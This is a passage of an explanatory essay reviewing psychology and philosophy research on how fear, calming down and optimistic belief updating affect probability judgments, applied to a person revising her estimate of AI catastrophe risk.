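The error is the difference between a person's first estimate and the base rate. S is how strongly the person responds to news in general, and A is the extra weight they give to good news. Across 123 people, S averaged 0.39 and A averaged 0.07.

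Suppose a woman with these average values puts her chance of being burgled at 40%, then learns that the base rate is 30%. She moves her estimate 46% of the way to the base rate, to 35.4%. She also puts her chance of card fraud at 20%, then learns that the base rate is again 30%. This time she moves only 32% of the way, to 23.2%. Her estimates averaged 30% before, which matched the base rates, and now average 29.3%, so learning two accurate statistics has made her slightly too optimistic.

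### Updating under threat

Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, tested whether fear changes this asymmetry. They told 19 people in London that at the end of the session they would have to give a filmed speech on a surprise topic to a panel of judges. These participants could see the panel's tables and chairs through a window, and had 30 seconds to attempt six hard maths problems. The 16 people in the control group had six easy problems and expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Everyone then did the updating task with 40 misfortunes. The fear was incidental because the speech had nothing to do with misfortunes such as burglary.

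For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between the size of their errors and the size of their revisions, separately for good and bad news. A high correlation means that the participant revised most where they had been most wrong. The control group had higher correlations for good news than for bad. In the threatened group this difference was not significant, because their correlations were higher than the control group's for bad news and about the same for good news. The two groups remembered the base rates equally well.

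People whose reported anxiety rose most tended to respond best to bad news. So did those with the largest rise in skin conductance, a measure of sweating that reflects physical arousal. Changes in the stress hormone cortisol were not linked to how people responded. The main analysis used ten predictors with only 27 people, so its results are fragile, but the links with anxiety and skin conductance also appeared in a simpler analysis of all 35 people.

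In a second experiment, 28 firefighters in Colorado did the task online between calls. The more anxious they said they felt, the smaller their asymmetry (r = −0.51). Anxious firefighters responded more to bad news, as the threatened Londoners had, but they also seemed to respond less to good news. The experiment didn't manipulate anxiety, so some other difference between the firefighters could explain the link.

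Neither experiment shows that fear made people's estimates more accurate. Garrett and colleagues report how people revised their estimates, but not how close the revised estimates came to the base rates. The first estimates in London were about right on average, which counts against the idea that calm people start out too optimistic.

The results also fit poorly with the first premise. If incidental fear raises estimates, the threatened group should have given higher first estimates than the control group, but its average was 29.8% and the control group's was 31.1%. However, the groups were small, and the published figures give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of threat that runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about three. Because these participants' averages varied so little, the average effect that Wake and colleagues found for likelihood estimates would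 be a rise of about two points here, which is within that interval.

It is also unclear whether integral fear reduces the asymmetry. In the experiments on wishful thinking, people leaned towards the answer that meant they were safe when the threat depended on what they were judging.

### Before, during and after the pandemic

Khalid and colleagues used the COVID-19 pandemic to study a prolonged threat. They tested 30 people in France in October 2019, 34 during the first lockdown in spring 2020, 31 in May 2021 and 28 in June 2022, after the lockdowns and the state of emergency had ended. The usual asymmetry appeared in 2019, faded in both pandemic groups and returned in 2022. It also shrank among 28 people from the 2019 group who repeated the task during the first lockdown.

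The threat of having to give a speech had made people respond better to bad news. During the pandemic, people responded less to good news, by about half a standard deviation, but their response to bad news did not change significantly. Both changes make updating more even, but only the first makes someone better at learning, since a person who ignored all news would also respond evenly to good and bad news.

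Khalid and colleagues also compared 12 mathematical models of how people revised their estimates. Outside the pandemic, the best was the model above, with its extra weight for good news. During the pandemic, the best was a model based on Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, with no extra weight for good news. In that model, someone who learns the true base rate keeps her view of how her own risk compares with other people's:

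new odds for herself = base-rate odds × (old odds for herself / old odds for the average person)

The researchers call this updating more rational, but the model was the best description of only an estimated 43% of the pandemic participants, compared with about 77% for the leading model outside the pandemic. People can also follow the pattern of Bayes' rule without revising far enough. When Khalid and colleagues fitted the whole sample with a Bayesian model that allowed for optimism, people revised only about 42% as much as the rule required. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* likewise reports that people often revise too little, a pattern termed "conservatism" in its abstract.

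People tested during the pandemic updated their estimates more evenly than people tested outside it. In their first estimates, they overestimated their risks less often, but by more when they did.

Khalid and colleagues did not measure anxiety, so they can't say whether fear caused the change. Everyone tested during the pandemic did the task online, while everyone else did it in a laboratory, which could have affected the results. However, Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, found the usual asymmetry in an online study, so testing people online does not by itself remove it.

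### The dispute over the task

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that the asymmetry is a statistical artefact and that they found no evidence of a real bias in their five experiments. One problem is that researchers compare a person's estimate of her own risk with a figure for other people.

Garrett and Sharot give the example of someone who puts her own chance of being robbed at 10% and the chance for someone like her at 40%. She then learns that the true figure for people like her is 30%. Researchers would normally count this as bad news, because 30% is higher than her own 10%. But robbery is rarer than she thought, and by the Bayesian formula she should lower her own estimate to about 7%. If she does, she will appear to be resisting bad news even though she has reasoned correctly.

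The two sides disagree about how much such cases matter. In two earlier studies, researchers also asked people about the average person's risk and used those answers to classify the news as good or bad. People still revised their estimates more after good news. Garrett and Sharot also found that people departed further from Bayes' rule after bad news than after good, which is more direct evidence of a real bias.

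Shah and colleagues also simulated 52 people who followed Bayes' rule perfectly and still appeared optimistic. Of these, 93% thought their own risk was below average. Garrett and Sharot reply that real people are different, because in their data the ratio of a person's own odds to the average person's odds averaged 1.12. But a mean ratio can be above 1 even when someone doesn't consider herself more at risk overall. If she thinks her odds are half the average for one event and double for another, her mean ratio is 1.25. Garrett and Sharot accept that a mean above 1 is compatible with people thinking themselves safer than others, and 84% of the participants in that data set did think so.

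Happy events allow another test, because a lower probability is bad news. If people simply revise downwards more easily than upwards, they should look pessimistic about happy events, and Shah and colleagues found that they do. Garrett and Sharot attribute this to the choice of events, most of which had base rates below the middle of the scale. When the base rate is low, a guess can be too high by more than it can be too low, which leaves more room to revise downwards. They simulated people who guessed at random and found that base rates like these produced false optimism about bad events and false pessimism about happy ones in every simulated experiment. When base rates were centred on the middle of the scale, false bias appeared in only 5% of experiments.

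Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, make a similar criticism of Shah and colleagues' study. For happy events in that study, the base rate differed from people's first estimates by an average of 13.6 points when the news was bad and 7.3 points when it was good, so people had more to correct after bad news. Marks and Baines used half of the same events, with more balanced gaps, and concluded that people still update optimistically when happy events are included.

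Garrett and Sharot's online study of 142 people used centred base rates. For bad events, people revised their estimates by an average of 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For happy events, they revised by 8.7 points after good news and 7.8 after bad news, a difference of less than one point. If a real preference for good news and a tendency to revise downwards add together, the preference would account for about 2.5 points of the 4.1-point gap for bad events, and the downward tendency for about 1.6. These are raw averages, and the difference between the two kinds of event was not significant once the researchers controlled for the size of people's errors and other factors.

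Researchers in this dispute then tested neutral events, such as buying laundry detergent, where people have little reason to prefer one answer. In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) found apparently biased updating in three preregistered studies with 300 people, but the results varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways they could not interpret.

Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reanalysed those data together with a fourth experiment by the same team. Three of four methods showed no significant bias, but with p-values of 0.06 and 0.07, these results are little evidence that none exists. In a new study of 100 people, their main analysis found no significant difference between upward and downward revisions (p = 0.74). Two of their other methods found a significant difference in one direction, and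 another found one in the opposite direction. These contradictory results support Burton and colleagues' complaint about methods, but the main result does not support their claim of a bias.

People seem to respond somewhat more to good news about their own risks than to bad news, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the choice of events and analysis. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* suggests that the two sides of this debate run an experiment together, which would probably help more than another exchange of papers.

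This dispute casts less doubt on the threat result. Garrett and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two groups, so an artefact that affected both equally could not explain the difference between them. Threat slightly changed the pattern of first estimates, but the difference in updating remained significant when the researchers controlled for that.

### Depressive realism

Some psychologists have made a related claim about depression. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported in 1979 that depressed students judged more accurately than others how little control they had over a light. The idea that depressed people see things more accurately became known as depressive realism. Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues tried to replicate the finding in 2022 and found no evidence that depressed people were more realistic. Judging control over a light is also very different from estimating the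 chance of a catastrophe.

Studies of belief updating don't support the idea either. Garrett and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients with major depression revised their beliefs more after bad news than healthy people did. They suggest that this could produce pessimism, which could make the world seem even more threatening. They also warn that being more sensitive to bad news could contribute to psychiatric problems if a sense of threat lasts too long or no longer matches reality. The reader's week of dread may have been too short for that, but it lasted much longer than the wait for a speech.

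### Risks to oneself and risks to everyone

Most of the evidence for optimistic updating concerns risks to oneself, but an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk and Population Base Rates?*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) asked 32 people to estimate their own risk and the average person's risk of each of 80 misfortunes. Participants saw the base rate for each misfortune and later estimated both risks again.

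People gave extra weight to good news about their own risks, whether the researchers defined good news by people's estimates of their own risk or of the population's. The results for beliefs about population risk were less consistent. When good news meant that an event was rarer in the population than the participant had thought, this bias disappeared after the researchers controlled for prior beliefs and other differences. This was mainly because people had overestimated population risks more often than they had underestimated them, so they received good news on about 45 events and bad news on about 31. The bias remained when the researchers defined good news by people's estimates of their own risk, but that is a less natural test of beliefs about the population.

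People's first estimates are more useful here than their revisions. The published averages imply that people put their own risk at about 31%, almost equal to the average base rate, and the average person's at about 36%, between four and five points too high. They thought they were safer than others mainly because they overestimated the danger to others. If that pattern held for AI, calm people would tend to overestimate the risk. However, the permitted answers ran from 3% to 77%, so guesses near the middle would have been too high. The events also all had base rates between 10% and 70%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe may be far lower.

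The reader can't hope to be the exception to extinction, as she might with burglary, so one common form of optimism is ruled out. Extinction also has no base rate to learn from, so she has to judge how good each argument is, and that judgment might itself be biased.

Suppose the asymmetry applies to AI anyway, at the average strength that Khalid and colleagues measured. A calm person sees a long series of expert estimates in random order, half of them 10% and half 50%, and revises her own estimate each time. If she gave equal weight to revisions in both directions, her estimate would average 30% in the long run. With a weight of 0.46 on good news and 0.32 on bad, it averages

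(0.46 × 10% + 0.32 × 50%) / (0.46 + 0.32) = 26.4%

Her optimism would therefore make her estimate about four points too low. If the reader's 20% were too low by the same amount, the best-supported value would be 24%, still much closer to 20% than to 50%. Someone in this example would have to respond seven times as strongly to good news as to bad to end up 15 points too low, and the measured ratio is about 1.4. Calm people could underestimate AI risk for other reasons, such as never having thought about it seriously, but this asymmetry alone is probably too weak to justify the 50% estimate made while frightened.

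A person can also respond correctly to bad news and still be wrong because their starting estimate was inaccurate. Suppose two people read an article that should double their odds of a catastrophe. The first is frightened, starts at 50% and doubles her odds, reaching 67%. The second is calm, starts at 20% and multiplies her odds by only 1.5, reaching 27%. If the earlier evidence supported 20%, the right answer is now 33%, so the calm person is six points too low and the frightened person is 33 points too high. If the earlier evidence supported 50%, the frightened person is exactly right and the calm person is 39 points too low. In both cases, the larger error comes mostly or entirely from the starting estimate.

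## What calming down does to an estimate

The fourth premise is that calming down removes the distortion without adding another. Some people calm down by waiting, some by working out why they were anxious, and some by seeking reassurance. Any of these could lower a doom estimate, but they don't all provide a good reason to lower it.

### Waiting for the fear to pass

If fear alone was keeping an estimate high, the estimate should fall as the fear fades. But a judgment that someone has already expressed can persist after the mood that influenced it has passed.

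Andrade and Ariely (2009), in *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making*, tested this with anger and money. Some students watched a film clip in which an arrogant boss fires an employee, and others watched an episode of *Friends*. Another student then offered each of them $2.50 out of $10 and would keep the rest. If they refused, neither student got anything. Among the 51 students who received this offer, 73% of the angry ones refused it, compared with 40% of the happy ones.

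The students then spent about 20 minutes on a task with neutral pictures. Afterward, the two groups no longer differed in how angry or happy they felt. When they played again with new partners and made the offers themselves, the students who had been angry kept $5.80 on average, and those who had been happy kept $6.50.

Leftover anger doesn't explain this well, because angry people tend to make less generous offers. Andrade and Ariely think the students were being consistent with their earlier choices. In their view, a student who had refused an unfair offer concluded that she cared about fairness, and then acted accordingly. The students' first decisions predicted their later offers, and once the researchers took those decisions into account, the film made no significant difference.

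The experiment compared anger with happiness, studied bargaining rather than probability estimates, and ended within about an hour. It shows that a passing emotion can have a lasting effect, but not that a frightened person's probability estimate would persist for a month.

Pocheptsova and Novemsky (2010), in *When Do Incidental Mood Effects Last?*, found that a passing mood has a lasting effect on people's judgment of something only if they are prompted to make that judgment while in the mood. In one study, people in a bad mood gave a painting lower ratings when they rated it immediately, but mood did not affect the ratings of people who first rated it five days later.

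The reader's friend provided just such a prompt by asking for a number on her worst night. Her 20% may therefore still be partly based on the 50% she remembers giving. Suppose the earlier estimate makes up a fifth of her calm one. If x is the estimate she would have given without it, then

0.2 × 50% + 0.8x = 20%

and x is 12.5%. In that case, waiting has removed too little of the distortion, and her calm estimate is still too high. Motivated reassurance would make it too low. She could be making both errors at once, and nobody has measured which is usually larger.

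### Working out where the fear came from

Anxious people can also try to identify what is making them anxious. Yip and Côté (2013), in *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker*, tested whether this protects people's decisions from unrelated anxiety. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research on Emotion From Psychological Science*, they assessed how well participants understood emotions, then told some to expect to give a video-recorded speech and others to prepare a grocery list. Anxiety about the speech reduced risk-taking more in people who were worse at understanding emotions. In a second experiment, this difference disappeared when the researchers told participants what was making them anxious.

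Neither result is about judged probability. The second experiment measured whether people were willing to sign up for a flu clinic, according to innovations report's *Higher Emotional Intelligence leads to better decision-making*. *Emotion, Decision, and Risk* (2012) reports that incidental emotions affected people's willingness to take risks but not their judgments of the amount of risk.

The method also has limited use when the fear comes from the danger itself. Côté told the Rotman School of Management that anxiety caused by the decision at hand can be useful information. When the reader asks herself why she is afraid, she finds that the main reason is AI, so she can discount only the part of her anxiety that came from lost sleep and worries about her job. If that part added seven percentage points, the rough estimate for incidental fear, removing it would lower her risk estimate from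 50% to 43%. She might also overcorrect, as some of DeSteno's participants did.

### Distance and reappraisal

Reappraisal means thinking about a situation differently so that it has less emotional effect. One form is distancing, in which people imagine the situation as far away. An experiment in *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* (Mayiwar and Björklund, 2021) comes closer than most to testing the fourth premise because it measured people's estimates of how likely events were.

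The 643 participants read about the effects of COVID-19 on work, and then thought of something about the pandemic that made them afraid or angry. Half imagined it happening to them right now, while the others imagined stepping back from it and pictured their lives in ten years. Everyone then rated how likely they were to experience five events, such as marrying someone wealthy or failing to find a job for six months.

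Distancing reduced fear much more than it changed people's estimates. Among people who had thought of something frightening, average fear was 3.21 on a seven-point scale after distancing, compared with 5.30 for those who imagined the event happening now. On a seven-point scale where higher scores mean more optimism, the average estimate across both emotions was 3.42 with distancing and 3.16 without, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.22). If doom estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of that size would be between four and five points.

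The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether distancing made people more optimistic or imagining the event in the present made them more pessimistic. An exploratory analysis suggested that distancing raised optimism by reducing fear, but participants reported their fear after making their estimates, so the analysis can't establish which changed first. There may also be a simpler explanation that doesn't involve emotion. One of the five events was doubling one's income within ten years of a first job, which may seem more likely to people who have just pictured a pleasant life ten years from now.

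If someone worried about AI does the same exercise and pictures what she will be doing in ten years, she has already assumed that AI will not have killed her by then. The exercise may help her sleep, but it gives her no reason to lower her estimate.

Mayiwar and Björklund adapted their method partly from Lerner and Keltner's fourth study, which had found that frightened people gave more pessimistic estimates than angry people. With 643 participants, Mayiwar and Björklund found no significant difference between the fear and anger groups (p = 0.76). Fear may still raise estimates compared with a neutral mood, but this result weakens the evidence from one of the main experiments behind the first premise.

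Other studies of reappraisal have measured risk-taking. Mayiwar and Björklund describe one by Heilman and colleagues in which people watched a frightening or disgusting film, and those who reappraised their emotions were less influenced by them in two gambling tasks. In another, by Sokol-Hessner and colleagues, thinking like a trader lowered people's physiological arousal and led them to take more risks. Shu et al. (2017) found that people who used strategies based on reappraisal to observe others objectively were less anxious and less risk-averse than people who empathised with them, and slept better the following night.

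A person who takes more risks isn't necessarily judging them better. According to Mayiwar and Björklund, Panno and colleagues found that people who habitually used reappraisal took more risks and were less sensitive to changes in the probability and size of a loss. The study compared people's existing habits, so reappraisal may not have caused this. But if it did, a calmer person might take more risks partly because she was paying less attention to the odds.

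### Imagining how things could go better

Picturing a disaster can make it seem more likely, so picturing something else might make it seem less likely. In *Worrying About the Future*, Jing, Madore and Schacter (2016) asked students to list 30 things they worried might happen in the next few years. The students rated how anxious each worry made them and how likely a bad outcome was, both on scales from 1 to 9. For some worries, they later imagined steps they could take to prevent the bad outcome. For others, they imagined that the bad outcome had already happened and that they were finding a better way to think about it.

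The students practised recalling a short video in detail before one of these sessions and did maths problems before the other. The memory practice helped them imagine their responses in more detail and led to larger falls in both anxiety and the judged likelihood of a bad outcome. The extra fall in judged likelihood was about 0.4 points when students planned how to prevent the outcome and about 0.6 points when they imagined coping with it.

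A plan can be a good reason to lower an estimate. A student who works out how to revise for an exam, and expects to follow the plan, is less likely to fail. Imagining how she would cope after failing doesn't make her less likely to fail, but students who did this also lowered their estimates. They may have treated their relief as evidence that failure was less likely, just as a frightened person can treat fear as evidence of danger.

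The first experiment included only 25 students, and its groups of worries were not well matched. In the coping task, the worries that students imagined after the memory practice had started with likelihood ratings 0.46 points higher, so about three-quarters of the extra fall in those ratings only closed a gap that was already there. Jing and colleagues tried to match the ratings more closely in a second experiment, and they report that it extended the first findings.

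The researchers didn't check whether the lower estimates were more accurate. Students made their ratings over about a week, but the events might not happen for years. The researchers left out of the analysis any event that a student had already experienced by a later session. That was reasonable for their purposes, but those were the only events for which they could have compared an estimate with an outcome.

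In a later study by the same researchers, *Preparing for What Might Happen* (2017), 26 students spent two minutes imagining each of 12 bad events, such as getting a poor exam grade. They then had five minutes per event to write as many better alternatives as they could, and afterwards rated the original events as less plausible. Ratings fell by about 0.3 points more, on a nine-point scale, for each additional alternative they wrote.

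This could correct a real error. The chances of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%, so someone who has thought only about catastrophe may have given the other outcomes too little probability. On her worst night, the reader may not have considered that AI progress could stall, that governments could restrict the most dangerous systems, or that researchers could learn to control them.

But participants only had to think of outcomes better than the original, not worse ones or other routes to the same bad result. This exercise would probably lower even an estimate that was already too low. If the reader also considered that companies might ignore the restrictions, or that a control method might work in tests and fail later, her estimate might go back up.

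Earlier work by Bentz, Williamson and Franks somewhat supports this concern. As Jing and colleagues describe it, both highly anxious and non-anxious people rated bad events as less plausible after thinking of three better outcomes for each. If the exercise corrected only errors caused by anxiety, it should have had little effect on people who weren't anxious. The non-anxious participants may also have been too pessimistic, but without actual outcomes to compare with their ratings, it is equally possible that the exercise made them too optimistic.

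### Challenging a probability in therapy

In cognitive therapy, the therapist helps the patient examine an anxious prediction by asking how likely the feared outcome is, what evidence there is for and against it, and what else could happen. The patient may then test the prediction in real life.

Suppose a man believes he has a 50% chance of losing his job over a mistake in a report. His therapist asks him to break this down into steps. He thinks there is a 50% chance that his manager will notice the mistake, a 40% chance that she will care if she notices it, and a 5% chance that she will fire him if she cares. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of losing his job, which he can later compare with what happens.

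He may recognise that he has made dozens of mistakes without being fired, but the reader has no such experience of powerful AI, and her therapist probably doesn't either. If she broke her estimate into steps, each would be another guess, and she could make the final estimate as small as she liked by adding more steps.

In therapy, a patient may lower her estimate of a risk before she feels better or afterwards. If she hears a good argument, lowers her estimate and then becomes less anxious, the argument probably helped to calm her. If she becomes less anxious first, perhaps because she is sleeping better, the lower estimate may only reflect her mood. The order doesn't show whether the new estimate is accurate, because a bad argument can also persuade a patient and then calm her.

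Researchers would have to measure anxiety and risk estimates repeatedly during treatment to establish which changes first. The experiments by Jing and colleagues can't show this, because the participants were students, not patients, and they rated their anxiety and the likelihood of a bad outcome in the same session.

In their study of the Worry Outcome Journal, LaFreniere and Newman found that participants improved more when a larger share of their worries failed to come true. This suggests that their relief depended partly on evidence, though people with less severe problems may also have recorded more far-fetched worries.

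Many trials have found that cognitive behavioural therapy reduces anxiety, but they usually judge success by patients' symptoms. A patient who used to think every headache was a tumour and now ignores them all may score well on an anxiety questionnaire. She is suffering less, but a doctor might still think she underestimates her risk.

### Reassurance and avoidance

Reassurance may make someone feel better even when it contains no information. Suppose the reader asks her mother whether AI will kill everyone, and her mother says it will all be fine. If her mother would say this whether or not a catastrophe was coming, the reader should not change her estimate.

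Asking an honest AI researcher is different because the answer is evidence about the risk. Suppose a researcher is twice as likely to say she isn't worried if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. Her saying so should halve the reader's odds of catastrophe, lowering the reader's estimate from 50% to 33%. A second researcher who reached the same view independently would lower it to 20%, which is where the reader ended up. But if the reader asked ten researchers and remembered only the two who weren't worried, she would be ignoring eight answers that could justify a higher estimate.

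Reassurance-seeking tends to produce this kind of selection even if everyone answers honestly. An anxious person keeps asking until she hears something comforting, so the last answer she gets is reassuring, whatever the experts think on average. The relief often doesn't last, so she asks again and collects another one-sided sample.

Avoidance also brings relief without providing evidence about the danger. If the reader has deleted her news apps and asked her friends not to mention AI, she has learned nothing from this about whether AI is dangerous. Even worrying can be a form of avoidance, according to research that Jing and colleagues review. People with generalized anxiety disorder tend to worry in abstract words, which cause less physical arousal than images and so help them avoid feeling the full force of their fear.

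Still, a break from the news could improve the reader's estimate. Jing and colleagues cite studies linking repeated thoughts about a future event to higher ratings of its plausibility. Rereading a warning doesn't make its arguments any stronger, so if reading the same warning twenty times had raised her estimate, stopping could undo some of the error.

She can test whether she is avoiding evidence by asking what she expects to find if she starts reading again. Suppose her estimate is 20%, but she thinks a month of careful reading is equally likely to leave it there or raise it to 40%. The average of the two is 30%, so her estimate should already be 30%. If her estimate reflects everything she believes, she can't expect new evidence to raise or lower it on average. But if she expects the articles to raise her estimate only by frightening her again, staying away from them protects her judgment.

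### What a test of accuracy would require

None of the studies of these methods compared people's estimates with actual outcomes both before and after they calmed down. The studies show that people gave lower estimates after some ways of calming down, but this is not evidence that their estimates became more accurate.

The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask students waiting for exam results how likely they were to have failed, then randomly assign half of them to a calming exercise. Everyone would give a second estimate before the results came out. Because the exams would already be over, neither fear nor calm could change the outcome.

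Suppose 15% of the students had failed. Bringing their average estimate down from 40% to 15% would have removed the bias. If the exercise had brought it down to 5%, the students would have become too optimistic, but the average would still be closer to the true rate than before.

The researchers should also check whether estimates fell more among students who had passed than among those who had failed. If everyone's estimate dropped by 25 points, the estimates would be right on average but no better at distinguishing students who had failed from those who had passed. Another check would be to try the method on students who were already calm and well calibrated. A method that removes only the effects of fear should leave their estimates unchanged, while one that makes people more hopeful would lower them too.

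## Revising an AI doom estimate made in distress

The reader can't test what estimate she would have given in a calmer week, but she knows she was terrified and had hardly slept when she gave her first one. Her terror didn't affect how likely a catastrophe was, so it isn't obvious that remembering it should change her mind about the risk. Philosophers disagree about whether learning about the state someone was in when she formed a belief should change that belief.

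### The pilot short of oxygen

*Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how well someone has been thinking, rather than about the subject of her thinking. Christensen's *Higher Order Evidence* (2010) gives the examples of learning that one is tired or drugged, or that other competent, well-informed people disagree.

In the best-known example, from *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) imagines a pilot who has calculated that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair people's reasoning without their noticing. Elga argues that the pilot should become much less confident about the fuel, even if she did the calculation perfectly.

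The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* puts numbers on a similar case. The pilot knows that her instruments support one answer or the other to a degree of 99%, but pilots at her altitude reach the right answer only half the time. If she relies on that success rate, her probability of having enough fuel is

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

The first term covers the case where she read the evidence correctly, and the second covers the case where she got it backwards. If pilots at that height were right 80% of the time, the same sum would give about 79%.

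Christensen, in *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, thinks she has to judge her reliability without using the reasoning she has grounds to doubt. He calls it blatantly irrational for her to argue that the altitude can't have affected her because her calculation shows she has enough fuel. The same rule would stop the reader from arguing that fear can't have distorted her estimate because AI really is as dangerous as she thought that night. It would also stop her from arguing a month later that fear must have distorted it because AI isn't that dangerous.

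The reader's case differs from the pilot's in two ways. A pilot who can't trust her calculation falls back to 50% because she has no idea which answer is right. The reader was already at 50%, and having no idea about AI is not a reason to think extinction is as likely as survival. The reader needs a different fallback, such as what she would conclude from the same articles when rested. Fear also tends to push risk estimates upward, if the experiments are right, whereas the pilot has no reason to think hypoxia makes people overestimate their fuel.

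The biggest difference between the reader and the pilot is that the reader's distress has passed. Christensen points out that someone with no reason to doubt her own thinking could look at the pilot's instruments and be confident that there is enough fuel. A month later, the reader is closer to that person than to the pilot. She can reread the articles and judge them again, instead of guessing how far to discount a conclusion she can't check. This only works if she still has the evidence, just as a pilot who has landed would need a record of the instrument readings.

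### Influences that have nothing to do with the truth

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) defines an irrelevant influence as anything that affected a belief but does not bear on whether it is true. Losing sleep fits this definition, and a person's upbringing may have affected her politics in the same way. Vavova argues that these influences can't all be a problem, because they are so common that hardly anyone would then be justified in believing anything.

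She describes an experiment in which you watch a video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, and conclude that they do. Afterwards, the experimenters tell you that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that primed them to misread the data, and that they can't tell you which video you saw. You would be reasoning badly if you replied that pets do help, that you believe they do, and that you must therefore have seen the ordinary video.

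Vavova argues that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule that would require independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken, because nobody could meet it for all their beliefs at once.

The experiments on incidental fear give the reader a modest independent reason to suspect that fear raised their estimate. They don't depend on any view about AI, and they suggest that frightened people tend to give higher probabilities, but not that fear alone usually moves people by 30 points. Vavova says that how far to revise depends on how strong the reason is and how large the influence probably was, so a modest reason to suspect a moderate influence justifies at most a limited cut.

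Elga proposes a narrower rule, that an irrelevant influence should worry someone only if it may have made them break their own standards of reasoning. In one of his examples, a scholar tosses a coin to choose between Oxford and Harvard, and the choice affects which side he later takes in a philosophical dispute. If both universities teach the same standards but their students defer too much to local experts, he should become less confident. If the universities teach different standards and their students apply them perfectly, Elga thinks the coin toss gives him no special reason for doubt.

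The reader probably still holds most of the standards she held when she was frightened. On an ordinary day, she would say that one researcher's opinion doesn't settle the question and that feeling sick with fear is not an argument. If she broke those standards that night, then under Elga's rule, she should become less confident. But suppose fear instead led her to give more weight to unprecedented dangers, and she still thinks that was right. Then her new standard may be better, and she would have no reason under Elga's rule to return to the old one.

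### Arguments for keeping the first estimate

A belief can have a bad origin and still be true. Someone told by a drunk that a bridge is out should still check the bridge. Ronald Dworkin, whom Vavova discusses, thought that people with good reasons for a belief could count it as luck that their upbringing led them to it. On this view, if the articles support an estimate of 50%, it doesn't matter that the reader was terrified when she read them.

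Vavova replies that this would let people ignore even the discovery that someone had hypnotised or brainwashed them. I think she is right, but Dworkin's point still limits what the reader can conclude. The reader's distress is a reason to put less trust in her 50% estimate, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low, and it doesn't support 20% or any other particular figure.

Some philosophers deny that higher-order evidence should affect the original belief at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that it is hard to find a consistent set of rules under which it should. If the pilot's instruments guarantee that she has enough fuel, a rule that she should doubt it conflicts with a rule that she should believe what her evidence guarantees. A further rule could settle which takes priority, but evidence of impaired thinking might cast doubt on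 that rule too.

On one version of this view, the pilot should remain confident about the fuel while believing that her confidence is probably irrational. Christensen shows how odd this is with an example adapted from Sophie Horowitz. A detective working late at night concludes that Lucy stole some jewels. His reliable partner tells him that he almost always misreads forensic evidence when he works late. If he stays sure that Lucy did it while admitting that the evidence probably doesn't support his conclusion, something has gone wrong. The reader would be in the same position if she kept her 50% estimate while admitting that she had been in no state to judge.

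A better objection is that ideal reasoners would do worse by heeding warnings that their judgment may be impaired. Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield both argue that someone who had responded perfectly to the evidence would usually become less accurate by discounting her conclusion. Caution would probably make the reader less accurate too if fear had left her reasoning intact. But she was not reasoning under ideal conditions, and feeling sure of a conclusion does not entitle anyone to claim to be an exception.

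There may also be no single right estimate. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational response, and that some worries about irrelevant influences then disappear. If careful people could reasonably give either 20% or 50%, fear may have moved the reader from one reasonable estimate to another. Vavova answers that the reader could still have violated her own standards in changing her estimate. If she didn't, her distress gives her no reason to abandon 50%, although 20% would still be reasonable after she calmed down.

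### Fear that fits the danger

Another defence of the frightened estimate is that some things really are frightening. Fear of a tiger is fitting, unlike fear of a house spider in a country with no dangerous spiders. The philosopher Sabine Roeser has argued that emotions such as fear and sympathy can help people notice morally important features of risky technologies, including who bears the danger and whether they agreed to it. If Roeser is right, treating the reader's fear purely as interference, like a shortage of oxygen, ignores what it may have helped the reader understand.

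But fear can be an appropriate response to a danger without indicating how probable it is. The reader's fear would have been appropriate whether the probability was 20% or 50%, so it can't help her choose between them. It may have helped her grasp the severity of extinction, or led her to read arguments she would otherwise have ignored. If it led her to those arguments, they can justify a higher estimate.

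A fear can also be *fitting* without being *useful*. The reader might have good reason to be afraid of AI, but lying awake over it does nothing to reduce the danger.

A related objection is that calm influences beliefs too. The reader lowered her estimate after sleeping well, which has no more bearing on what AI will do than sleeping badly. It would be a double standard to reject 50% because of how she felt at the time but accept 20% without asking whether her feelings influenced that estimate too. Feeling clear-headed doesn't prove that she is thinking clearly, either. Elga quotes a pilots' magazine's warning that people with hypoxia may feel more confident and relaxed than usual.

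Vavova's rule can break the symmetry, but only with evidence. In one of her variations on the Oxford case, a student there has reason to think that Harvard's leading philosopher is far more charismatic than Oxford's, and so more likely to sway students with bad arguments. The student can then trust his own side more without assuming that its conclusion is true. The reader would similarly need independent evidence that rested people judge uncertain dangers better than terrified ones. The terrorism experiments and the worry journals provide some, but the research on optimism bias and on wishful thinking under threat weakens the case. I would still put more trust in someone who has slept, mainly because she can check her own reasoning more easily, though this helps only if she does check it.

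### The dispute among people worried about AI

Some people who take AI risk seriously have had this argument about each other, much of it on LessWrong, an online forum where the risk has been a central topic for years. In a post called "Here's the exit", a contributor known as Val told readers who were terrified of AI that their fear came largely from older pain unrelated to AI. He compared the fear to an addiction and urged them to get sober by facing the pain instead of using thoughts of doom to avoid it.

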